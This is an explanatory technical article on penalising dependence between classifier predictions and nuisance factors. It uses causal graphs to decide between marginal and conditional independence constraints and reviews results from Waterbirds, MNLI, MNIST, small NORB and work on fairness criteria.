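# Training classifiers to ignore nuisance factors: independence penalties, conditional independence and distribution shift

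## Nuisance factors and the shifts that expose them

A nuisance factor is a property of the data that affects a model's input but should not affect its prediction. Examples are the background when a model identifies animals in photographs, and the hospital that took the image when a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. If a nuisance factor is associated with the correct answer in the training data, a model can score well by relying on it, then fail on data where the association is weaker or reversed. One remedy is to add a term to the training objective that grows with the statistical dependence between the model's predictions and the nuisance factor.

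Waterbirds, a dataset of doctored bird photographs, has become a common test of the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto water or land scenes from another. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar birds count as waterbirds, and the rest as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained a standard image network on these images in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in training, but was 60.0% on the worst combination.

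The label Y is what the model has to predict (here the kind of bird), and the input X is the image. A network first turns X into a representation φ(X), a list of internal features, and then computes its prediction f(X) from those features. Z is the nuisance factor, here the background. The causal feature C is the part of the input whose relation to the label stays fixed when the association between nuisance and label changes. Here it is the bird itself, with its bill and feet. The main difficulty is that datasets almost never record C. Some do include an environment label E, which gives the source of each example, such as a hospital or a camera. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises only the average loss over the training examples. Worst-group accuracy, the 60.0% figure above, is the lowest accuracy across groups, where each group is one combination of label and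 nuisance value.

The problem persists in newer and much larger models. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, fine-tuned CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models pre-trained on captioned images, and got worst-group accuracies of 72.6% and 70.3% on Waterbirds. When every bird in the training set matched its background, these accuracies dropped to 23.8% and 19.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models of this kind without training them on the birds, and found that swapping the scene behind the same bird still changed the models' confidence. When they withheld answers below a confidence threshold, set so that about 80% of images got an answer, the rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Models that describe images in words have a related tendency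 to report absent objects, which *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes partly to the typical scenes in which those objects appear during training.

The literature has several names for this problem. The full title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists four of them, the last being group-distributional non-robustness. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was in fact watching its questioner for cues.

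### Independence and conditional independence

A toy version of the bird problem makes the statistics exact. Half the birds are waterbirds (Y = 1) and half are landbirds (Y = 0). The background is water (Z = 1) or land (Z = 0), and in the training data it agrees with the bird in 90% of cases. The input consists of two binary features. Feature B reads the background without error, so B = Z. Feature C comes from the bird, say from a blurry view of its feet, and agrees with Y in 80% of cases. Its errors have nothing to do with the background. These are the shares of the training data that fall in each cell:

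| Bird and background | C = 1 | C = 0 | Share of the row with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (Y = 1, Z = 1) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land (Y = 1, Z = 0) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |
| Landbird on water (Y = 0, Z = 1) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Landbird on land (Y = 0, Z = 0) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 20% |

Two variables are independent if knowing one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. For C and Z, this means P(C | Z) = P(C), written C ⊥ Z. They are conditionally independent given Y if the same holds among examples that share a label, so that P(C | Z, Y) = P(C | Y), written C ⊥ Z | Y.

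The table satisfies the second condition and violates the first. C equals 1 in 80% of waterbird images and 20% of landbird images, whatever the background. Across both kinds of bird, C equals 1 in 74% of images with water (0.37 out of 0.50) and 26% of images with land. The bird's feet correlate with the background only because water scenes contain more waterbirds. The predictions of a classifier that used only the bird would also correlate with the background.

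We might impose either of two independence constraints on a classifier. The marginal constraint, f(X) ⊥ Z, requires predictions to be independent of the nuisance factor Z across the whole dataset. The conditional constraint, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, requires this only among examples with the same label Y. Which constraint suits a dataset depends on how the data was generated.

### Reading an independence from a causal graph

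A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow from cause to effect. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use one that fits the birds:

Y → C → X ← Z, with a dashed two-headed link between Y and Z.

The species determines the bird's features, which together with the background determine the image. The dashed link represents an association in which neither variable causes the other.

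Such a link can arise through confounding or selection, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with reviews. Under confounding, a third variable influences both the nuisance factor and the label. If books attract more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, then product type links a review's sentiment to its helpfulness votes. Under selection, the link comes from how the data were chosen. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre and rating are then correlated in the dataset, whether or not they are correlated outside it.

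A graph implies that two variables are independent if every path between them is closed, ignoring the direction of the arrows. This test is called d-separation. An intermediate variable normally leaves a path open, and conditioning on it (looking only at examples that share its value) closes the path. The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet, which closes the path unless we condition on it or on one of its effects. Selecting examples can therefore open a path. For example, keeping only films with 100 reviews conditions on an effect of both genre and rating.

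In the bird graph, two paths connect Z and C. The path through X is closed because X is a collider. The path through Y is open, but conditioning on Y closes it. Hence C ⊥ Z | Y holds, while C ⊥ Z generally does not, as in the table. This follows from the graph alone, whether confounding or selection produced the dashed link, but it depends on the arrow from label to input. When the input causes the label, as when a review's text affects how many votes it gets, different independences can hold.

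### Correlation shift

The association between bird and background is the part of this picture that can vary from place to place. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, express this as a family of distributions, one for each environment e:

P_e(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P_e(Z | Y) · P(X | Y, Z).

Only the middle factor, which describes how often each kind of bird appears against each background, has a subscript and changes across the family. The proportion of waterbirds, P(Y), stays the same, and so does the way a given bird on a given background produces an image, P(X | Y, Z). A move from one member of the family to another is a correlation shift. In one member, the balanced distribution P°, Y and Z are independent.

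Veitch and colleagues restrict P(Y) to be fixed because a change in the mix of labels, called label shift, alters a model's expected loss even where no nuisance is involved. Suppose that 90% of the birds in some new place are waterbirds, but each kind of bird appears against each background as often as before. In the toy problem, the background still matches the bird 90% of the time and C still matches it 80% of the time, so neither feature has become less reliable. A model's predicted probabilities will be off, but Bayes' theorem can correct them if the new proportions are known, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*.

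A correlation shift also differs from the arrival of new nuisance values, such as birds on snow when the training set has only water and land. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with coloured shapes. If most training ellipses are blue and most hearts red, the correlation is spurious, and a model may learn colour instead of shape. If red is merely rare in training, they call it low-data drift, and if red never occurs, unseen data shift. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish correlation shift from diversity shift, which is the appearance or disappearance of feature values. They measure both on scales from 0 to 1. Their correlation score adds up how far P(Y | Z) has moved for each value that occurs in both datasets, with more weight on common values. In the toy background example, a fall in agreement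 from 90% to 10% scores 0.8 for correlation shift and 0 for diversity shift. When they estimated the two scores for existing benchmarks, most had a lot of one shift and little of the other.

The distinction matters for penalties on dependence, because nobody can use photographs without snow to estimate how predictions depend on it. A related problem arises when the nuisance and the label agree perfectly in training. Every waterbird then appears on water, so predictions for waterbirds can't be compared across backgrounds. Makar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every combination of label and nuisance value that would occur under independence also occurs in the training distribution.

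### What plain training learns

In the toy problem one can work out exactly what plain training converges to, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The best prediction adds up the evidence from the two features, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a waterbird divided by the probability of a landbird). Since the labels are balanced, the sum starts at zero. Since B and C are independent given Y, each makes its own contribution:

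- B contributes plus or minus ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.
- C contributes plus or minus ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

When the features disagree, the trained classifier predicts the class that B indicates. An image with a water background and the feet of a landbird gets log-odds of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which is a 69% probability of a waterbird. Feature C changes the predicted probability but never the predicted class, which depends only on the background.

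| Rule | Training data (Z agrees with Y in 90%) | Balanced (50%) | Reversed (10%) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow B (plain training) | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Follow C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A classifier that follows C is ten percentage points less accurate on the training distribution than one that follows B, but it is more accurate once the background agrees with the bird in fewer than 80% of the images seen in use. The same threshold applies to the training images. If the background had agreed with the bird in fewer than 80% of them, plain training would have given C more weight than B, and the classifier's decisions would have followed the bird.

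Nothing in the training data marks B as the nuisance, and judged by that data alone, B is the better feature. Puli and colleagues argue more generally that any single distribution has one fixed relation between inputs and labels, so we cannot tell from it which parts of that relation will change. That knowledge has to come from outside the data. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) lists nuisance annotations, which record the value of Z for each training example, among the usual forms of this knowledge.

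In the toy problem, unlike in real images, the nuisance has its own feature, which one could simply delete. Puli and colleagues give an example where this is impossible because both input features contain the nuisance. The label is a random number y, the nuisance z is a noisy copy of y, and the features are y − z and y + z, each with added noise. If z becomes a noisy copy of −y instead, the predictor that was best in the first setting does worse than one that ignores the input. Yet the sum of the features is 2y plus noise, which doesn't depend on z, so a good representation exists, though training still has to find it.

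### The penalised objective

An independence penalty is a way of steering the search. In place of the average loss alone, one minimises

average loss + λ · D,

where D estimates how far the predictions (or the representation) violate the chosen constraint, and the number λ ≥ 0 sets how much that counts. With λ = 0 this is plain training.

In the toy problem, the loss is the error rate, and D is the difference between the two backgrounds in how often a rule answers "waterbird", computed within each label and then averaged. The rule that follows B has an error of 0.10 and the largest possible D, 1, so its error plus λD is 0.10 + λ. The rule that follows C has an error of 0.20 and a D of 0, so its total is lower once λ exceeds 0.1. A rule that always answers "waterbird" also has a D of 0, but its total is higher than C's because its error is 0.50. Training a real network requires a differentiable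 D that can be estimated from small batches of data. The main choices are a second network that tries to recover Z from the predictions, an estimate of mutual information, and a kernel-based distance between distributions.

The idea is older than deep learning. Statisticians call a quantity pivotal if its distribution does not depend on a problem's unknown nuisance parameters. Student's t statistic is the textbook example, because its distribution for normally distributed data does not depend on the unknown variance. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) applied the idea to classifiers in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*. Their motivation was particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulations whose settings they know only approximately, and want outputs that do not vary with those settings. They stated both the marginal and the conditional constraint, and introduced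 λ for cases where no classifier is both optimal and pivotal, such as the toy problem. Physicists had also tried penalised losses without a second network, and *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) treats the adversarial version as an extension of these.

Two other fields, domain adaptation and fairness research, had arrived at similar constraints. Domain adaptation is the study of how to train on data from one source for use on another. According to Duarte and colleagues, its adversarial methods had aimed to make an intermediate representation indistinguishable between two domains, whereas the physicists had to handle a continuum of settings and constrained only the final output. In fairness research, Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the marginal constraint is called demographic parity, and the conditional one is called equalized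 odds.

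## Choosing the independence constraint from the causal graph

A predictor that uses only the causal feature C gives the same output on every background when C is fixed, so it satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | C. Datasets almost never record C, so we usually cannot penalise departures from this condition directly. The penalty has to use variables that datasets do record, which are the label Y, the nuisance factor Z and sometimes the environment E. Which of these can replace C depends on how the data were generated.

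### Replacing the causal feature with the label

In the bird graph, where the species determines the bird's features, the label can take C's place. The argument needs two facts:

- Z ⊥ C | Y, as the previous section read off the graph. Among birds of one kind, the background carries no information about the bird's own features.
- Z ⊥ f(X) | (C, Y). Once the bird's features and its kind are fixed, the background carries no information about the prediction. This holds for any predictor that uses only C.

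For a background z and a kind of bird y, sum over the possible values c of the causal feature:

P(f | z, y) = Σ_c P(f | c, z, y) · P(c | z, y) = Σ_c P(f | c, y) · P(c | y) = P(f | y).

The first step applies the law of total probability. In the next step, we drop z from the left factor by the second fact and from the right factor by the first. The final expression doesn't contain z, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which is the conditional constraint.

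In general, satisfying the conditional constraint doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores the background, because a network can combine image features in a way that uses the background and still satisfies the constraint. In the toy problem, however, the guarantee holds. Let r(z, c) be the probability that a rule answers "waterbird" on background z with feature value c. Among waterbirds, the constraint requires 0.8·r(1, 1) + 0.2·r(1, 0) to equal 0.8·r(0, 1) + 0.2·r(0, 0). Among landbirds, it requires the same with 0.8 and 0.2 swapped. Both equations hold only if r(1, c) = r(0, c) for each c, so the rules that satisfy the conditional constraint are exactly those that ignore the background.

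The marginal constraint penalises the good feature. C equals 1 in 74% of water images and 26% of land images, a gap of 0.48, though the gap within each kind of bird is zero. For the three rules from the previous section, the figures are:

| Rule | Error | Gap within labels | Gap across all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow B (the background) | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow C (the bird) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.48 |
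| Always "waterbird" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With the conditional penalty, C still has the lowest total for every λ above 0.1. With the marginal penalty, C has the lowest total of the three only for λ between about 0.19 and 0.63, and above that the constant answer does. If the marginal constraint holds exactly, no rule, even a randomized one, gets more than 57% of the training images right. A rule without randomness must either give a constant answer or follow C on one background and contradict it on the other. The second kind of rule is right half the time, and every answer it gives depends on the background.

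*Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) starts from the same conditional independence constraint but relaxes it to reduce computation. It requires only zero correlation between the extracted feature and a set of observed variables, adjusted for the label, that act as surrogates for the nuisance.

### When the label is too coarse

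The independence Z ⊥ C | Y can fail because the causal feature may vary with the source of the data even among examples that share a label. Handwriting differs from person to person, so the shapes of the digit 7 may differ between collections, and patients with the same disease may differ in build between hospitals. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) studies this problem with the data source as the nuisance.

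In their small counterexample to the conditional constraint, the input is two numbers, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is an offset that depends on the source. The label is 1 when c is at least 0.

| Source | Offset a | Range of c, label 1 | Range of c, label 0 | Range of x₁, label 1 | Range of x₁, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
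| New source | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In training, the offsets happen to cancel the differences in c, so for each label x₁ has the same distribution in both sources and satisfies the conditional constraint. A threshold at 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In the new source, the same threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of the positive examples, and its accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c and predicts the label correctly in every source, but it violates the constraint. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the conditional constraint does not lead to this error if the distribution of C given Y is the same in every source.

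Their remedy is to condition on something finer than the label. An object, in their terms, is a set of inputs that share the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from several angles, or an image and its rotated copies. Since the object fixes C, comparing inputs from the same object comes close to conditioning on C itself. With birds, one would compare the same cut-out bird on water and on land. The training objective becomes

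average loss + λ · Σ dist(φ(x_j), φ(x_k)),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs that show the same object but come from different sources. The loss term keeps the representation informative, because a constant φ would make every distance zero.

A synthetic test gave this idea some support. One input feature had a simple linear relation to the label. This relation was noiseless in one training source, noisy in 10% of cases in the other and pure noise in the test source. A second, stable feature had a more complicated relation to the label that was the same in every source. Plain training reached 57.6% accuracy on the test source. Six methods that match the distribution of representations across sources, three of them within each label, scored between 53.0% and 64.7%. Matching inputs that shared a value of the stable feature raised accuracy to 77.8%. The stable feature had a similar distribution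 in both training sources, so the counterexample above doesn't explain why the label-conditional methods failed. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the easy feature first and keeps it, because small shifts in the representation are enough to satisfy the penalty.

Most datasets don't record which inputs share an object. For these they propose MatchDG, which guesses the matches:

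1. Pair each input at random with inputs of the same class from other sources.
2. Train a representation that pulls the paired inputs together and pushes inputs of different classes apart.
3. Every few passes through the data, pair each input again with its nearest same-class neighbours in the new representation.
4. When this settles, train the classifier with the matching penalty on the final pairs.

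The procedure assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than two inputs of different classes. In one experiment, models were trained on handwritten digits rotated by 30° and 45° and tested on digits rotated by 0° and 90°. MatchDG scored 69.7%, compared with 59.7% for plain training and 80.4% for MatchDG's penalty with the true matches. In the setting with all the training angles, only 29% of its guessed matches were correct, so better matching could plausibly bring its score closer to the score with true matches.

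The results on chest X-rays were mixed. Mahajan and colleagues shifted down every training image that showed no pneumonia, did not shift the test images, and held out each of three collections in turn. A version of MatchDG that also matched images to their own altered copies improved on plain training by about 9 points on one collection (64.3% against 55.1%) and by about 4 on another. It made no difference on the third, and two methods without matching did better there.

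### When the input causes the label

So far we have assumed that the label causes the input. Veitch and colleagues also cover the case where the input causes the label. They start with a counterfactually invariant predictor, whose output for an input would have been the same if the nuisance had taken another value. Such a predictor can use only the part of the input that the nuisance doesn't affect, which plays the role of C here. They then apply d-separation to that part and Z, and the resulting independence condition depends on which of three cases applies.

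If the label causes the input, as in the bird graph, the conditional constraint f(X) ⊥ Z | Y follows, whether confounding or selection links the nuisance to the label.

If the input causes the label and a common cause links the nuisance to the label, the marginal constraint f(X) ⊥ Z follows. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, and the nuisance is the review's sentiment. Half the reviews are about books and half about clothes, and half are detailed, independently of the product. Book reviews are positive and clothes reviews negative, and readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Half of the positive reviews are detailed, and so are half of the negative ones, so a predictor that uses only detail satisfies the marginal constraint. But among the helpful reviews, only half of the positive ones are detailed, while all of the negative ones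 are, because readers vote a clothes review helpful only if it is detailed. In the graph, the label is a collider on the path from detail to sentiment, and conditioning on it opens the path. A conditional penalty would therefore discourage the model from using detail, which is the feature it should use.

If the association comes from selection instead, the conditional constraint is again the right one, provided the association is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious. This means that the label depends on the input only through C once the nuisance is known. Suppose, for example, that only detail affects helpfulness, and that the dataset keeps only reviews that are helpful or positive. Every negative review in it is then helpful, and so more likely to be detailed, while the positive reviews include both helpful and unhelpful ones. Detail and sentiment are therefore correlated across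 the dataset, but not among helpful reviews. The association would not be purely spurious if enthusiasm made reviewers write longer and more helpful reviews. Sentiment would then affect helpfulness through the text, and conditioning on helpfulness would open a path between sentiment and the rest of the text.

Veitch and colleagues warn that the two constraints are generally incompatible, and that imposing the wrong one may leave the classifier relying on the nuisance or discard useful information. They also note that the constraint removes more than it should if C and Z share a common cause of their own.

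### Four kinds of association

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this analysis to datasets with several nuisance factors. They sort the factors into four kinds by their relation to the label. An independent factor has no association with the label, though its own distribution may change. The other three kinds are associated with the label because the label causes the factor, a common cause affects both, or selection depends on both. C then satisfies the following constraints.

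| Relation of nuisance to label | If the input causes the label | If the label causes the input |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | f ⊥ Z, with or without conditioning on Y | f ⊥ Z, with or without conditioning on Y |
| Label causes nuisance | f ⊥ Z given Y | f ⊥ Z given Y |
| Common cause | f ⊥ Z | f ⊥ Z given Y |
| Selection | f ⊥ Z given Y | f ⊥ Z given Y |

Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor which violates a constraint that C satisfies will have higher risk on some distribution in the family than on others. No constraint in the left-hand column is valid in all four rows, so no method with a single fixed constraint can give equal risk across the family for every kind of shift. They suggest that this explains why no method did well on every dataset in benchmark studies.

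The theorem depends on the one cell of the table where the input causes the label and a common cause links the label and the nuisance. Conditioning on the label is correct in every other cell, so someone who knows that the label causes the input can use the conditional constraint without knowing why the label and nuisance are associated. For example, Kaur and colleagues class the background in Waterbirds as an effect of the label, because Sagawa and colleagues chose each background to suit the bird. Makar and colleagues instead draw a non-causal link between label and background. Both descriptions lead to the conditional constraint.

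Kaur and colleagues class the mention of demographic groups in online comments as confounded with the toxicity label. They also class the region of a satellite image as confounded with land use, because some regions are over-represented for some uses. In a tumour-detection dataset, they treat the hospital as independent of the label, since hospitals differ in how they stain slides. A statistical test can distinguish an independent factor from the other three kinds. Distinguishing those three from each other using data alone requires that every nuisance factor is recorded, that those associated with the label are all of one kind, and that C has the same distribution in every environment. If these conditions don't hold, distinguishing them requires knowing how the data were generated.

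Suppose the environments are hospitals, more women attend one hospital than another, and the hospitals use different mixes of scanners. Body shape then correlates with scanner type even among patients with the same diagnosis, because both vary with the hospital. The counterexample of Mahajan and colleagues has the same problem, and here comparing patients within each hospital fixes it. The constraint becomes f ⊥ Z | (Y, E), or f ⊥ Z | E in the confounded cell. Kaur and colleagues recommend conditioning on E whenever it might correlate with C. This works only if the nuisance still varies within environments, so it doesn't help when each hospital has one type of scanner.

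### Constraints that use only the environment

Many methods never see Z. They have several training environments and require something to stay constant across them. Three requirements are common:

- φ ⊥ E: the representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- φ ⊥ E | Y: it has the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label.
- Y ⊥ E | φ: the label has the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same representation.

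The last is the basis of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label given the representation, E[Y | φ], doesn't vary between environments. In the paper's example, cows are on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference shows that pasture is an unreliable cue, and pooling the two sets of pictures hides that difference.

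The toy problem shows how the three requirements differ. Suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other.

| Quantity | B, first environment | B, second environment | C, both environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the feature equals 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| How often it equals 1 among waterbirds | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of waterbirds when it equals 1 | 90% | 80% | 80% |

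C satisfies all three requirements. But B, the background, also satisfies φ ⊥ E, because half of the images in each environment show water. A penalty enforcing φ ⊥ E would therefore be zero for a classifier that relied entirely on the background. The other two requirements exclude B, but only because of a ten-point difference between environments. When Z is known for each image, the penalised gap is as large as possible.

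The remaining two constraints differ when the mix of labels changes. Suppose 90% of the birds in the second environment are waterbirds. When C equals 1, the share of waterbirds is 80% in the first environment and 97% in the second, so C violates Y ⊥ E | φ. It still satisfies φ ⊥ E | Y, since 80% of waterbirds have C = 1 in both environments. When the input causes the label, a feature can instead satisfy Y ⊥ E | φ and violate φ ⊥ E | Y. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂, and the spread of x₁ differs between environments. The relation of y to x₁ stays fixed, so IRM keeps x₁. Methods that match feature distributions would discard x₁ because its distribution changes.

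*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) formally derives each of the three requirements for a counterfactually invariant representation from a different causal graph. The requirement φ ⊥ E | Y comes from the anti-causal graph. Imposing a requirement is justified only if the graph it was derived from is the right one.

IRM also has to be turned into a penalty. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

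Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The gradient measures how much the loss in that environment would change if one rescaled the output slightly. If it is zero everywhere, the same scaling suits every environment.

A small IRM penalty is weak evidence of invariance. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that has a tiny penalty and matches the ideal invariant predictor on almost all the training data, but matches the plainly trained predictor on almost all the test data. Large networks pose a simpler problem because they often fit their training data perfectly. Mahajan and colleagues found that as a network's training error approached zero, its IRM penalty did too, even under plain training. Their own matching penalty did not, because it compares representations instead of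 losses.

### The same constraints as definitions of fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as race, choosing a constraint means choosing a definition of fairness. Counterfactual fairness, which is the same condition as counterfactual invariance, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute had been different. Veitch and colleagues point out that it implies demographic parity (the marginal constraint) or equalized odds (the conditional constraint), depending on the causal structure. They leave open whether the causal structure should decide which definition is ethically right.

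Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X), which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for every group. They work through three ways in which a dataset can acquire a bias, and in each one counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different criterion:

- Measurement error leads to demographic parity. For example, race may affect whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one.
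- Selection on the label leads to equalized odds. People with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are richer people, so a dataset of test results links wealth to disease.
- Selection on the inputs leads to calibration. A bank's records cover only those who chose to deal with it, and that choice depends on their finances and on the protected attribute.

These equivalences assume that the association is purely spurious and that no causal effects happen to cancel out.

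The criteria generally can't all hold at once, as the toy problem shows. The rule that follows C satisfies the conditional constraint exactly but badly violates calibration, because its "waterbird" predictions are correct 97% of the time on water and 31% of the time on land.

To test the correspondence, Anthis and Veitch took a dataset of personal incomes, added a simulated protected attribute, and introduced each bias in turn. Their predictor averaged the predictions for both values of the attribute, without using a penalty. The gap in the matching criterion was at most 0.004, while gaps in the other two ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. Accuracy on unbiased data improved only slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0% under measurement error and from 85.7% to 86.6% under selection on the label, and did not improve under selection on the inputs. With real attributes, the counterfactual is uncertain. Anthis and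 Veitch leave open, for example, whether a Black defendant's white counterpart would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) connects the conditional constraint to robustness for anti-causal data. In this setting, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds is risk-invariant, meaning it has the same expected loss on every distribution in the family. Conversely, algorithms that produce accurate risk-invariant predictors come close to satisfying equalized odds.

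### Accuracy with matching and mismatched constraints

Veitch and colleagues tested their theorem on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They built two tasks in which the nuisance was sentiment, measured by star rating. In the causal task, the model predicts whether readers found a review helpful. In the anti-causal task, it predicts whether the product carries the tag "Clothing", which affects what the reviewer writes. They controlled the association between label and sentiment by choosing which reviews to include in the clothing task, and by making the number of votes needed to count as helpful depend on sentiment in the helpfulness task. Label and sentiment agreed in 30% of training reviews, and this share varied across the test sets. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on about 58,000 reviews for the causal task and 158,000 for the anti-causal one, training separate models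 with the marginal and the conditional penalty over a wide range of λ.

Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the association in the test data moved away from its training value. On the helpfulness task, accuracy was worse than chance once label and sentiment agreed in 80% of reviews. The most robust models used the penalty that matched the task's causal graph, which was the marginal penalty for helpfulness and the conditional penalty for clothing. They were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they no longer relied on sentiment. The two tasks had very similar text and nuisance factors but favored different penalties, which is good evidence that the causal structure matters. However, the experimenters created both associations.

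Their other test used an association already present in the data. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" are much more often contradictions. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote each second sentence to fit a label they had been given. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on plain training. When λ was too large, the model predicted the same label for every pair, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

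Kaur and colleagues ran a broader comparison. Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), takes the relation of each nuisance factor to the label as an input, looks up the constraint, and adds a kernel-based penalty for each factor. They compared it with plain training and 14 other methods on three image datasets:

- MNIST digits, in two classes. Colour agreed with the label in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments and in 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only the digit's shape could reach 75%.
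- Small NORB, photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting was strongly correlated with the category in training and uncorrelated with it in testing.
- Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy as the measure.

Each dataset also had a version with a nuisance factor independent of the label: rotation for the digits, camera angle (azimuth) for the toys, and added darkness or rain for the birds.

| Dataset and shifting factor | Plain training | Best of the 14 other methods | CACM |
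|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| MNIST, rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Small NORB, azimuth | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Small NORB, both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

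The large gains come where the nuisance is associated with the label. For rotation and azimuth alone, CACM imposes the same constraint as several of its competitors, uses the same information and gets about the same accuracy. With both shifts on MNIST it is still the best method, but 54.1% is not far above a coin toss. (For the last row, an appendix table gives CACM 84.5%, the same figure as for the background alone.)

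Kaur and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which constraint to choose. They used one method on small NORB with shifting lighting and changed only the constraint.

| Constraint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| f ⊥ Z | 72.7% |
| f ⊥ Z given E | 76.2% |
| f ⊥ Z given Y | 79.7% |
| f ⊥ Z given Y and E | 85.4% |

Even the wrong constraints beat plain training, which reached 65.5%. So part of CACM's advantage comes from penalising dependence on lighting in any form, and a further 13 points come from conditioning on the right variables. Conditioning on the environment matters here because each environment contains different toys, so C varies with E. On MNIST, where the digits in every environment come from the same pool, also conditioning on E raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. Kaur and colleagues also built three synthetic datasets, one for each kind of label-associated nuisance. As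 the theorem predicts, the conditional constraint did better when the label caused the nuisance or selection linked them, and the marginal constraint did better when the two were confounded.

The design favours CACM in part because it received the colour of each digit and the lighting of each toy, which the other methods did not. But attribute labels alone don't account for the difference in accuracy. On the synthetic dataset where the label caused the nuisance, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods the nuisance values as environment labels, and the best of them reached 75.0%, against 89.3% for CACM. On Waterbirds with weather, they made every combination of background and weather an environment. Some methods improved and others got worse, and the best reached 57.7%. In the original Waterbirds comparison, the other methods already had the backgrounds. Kaur and colleagues also swapped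 the roles of lighting and azimuth in CACM, so that it had all the labels but the wrong constraints, and its accuracy on small NORB with both shifts fell from 69.6% to 65.1%.

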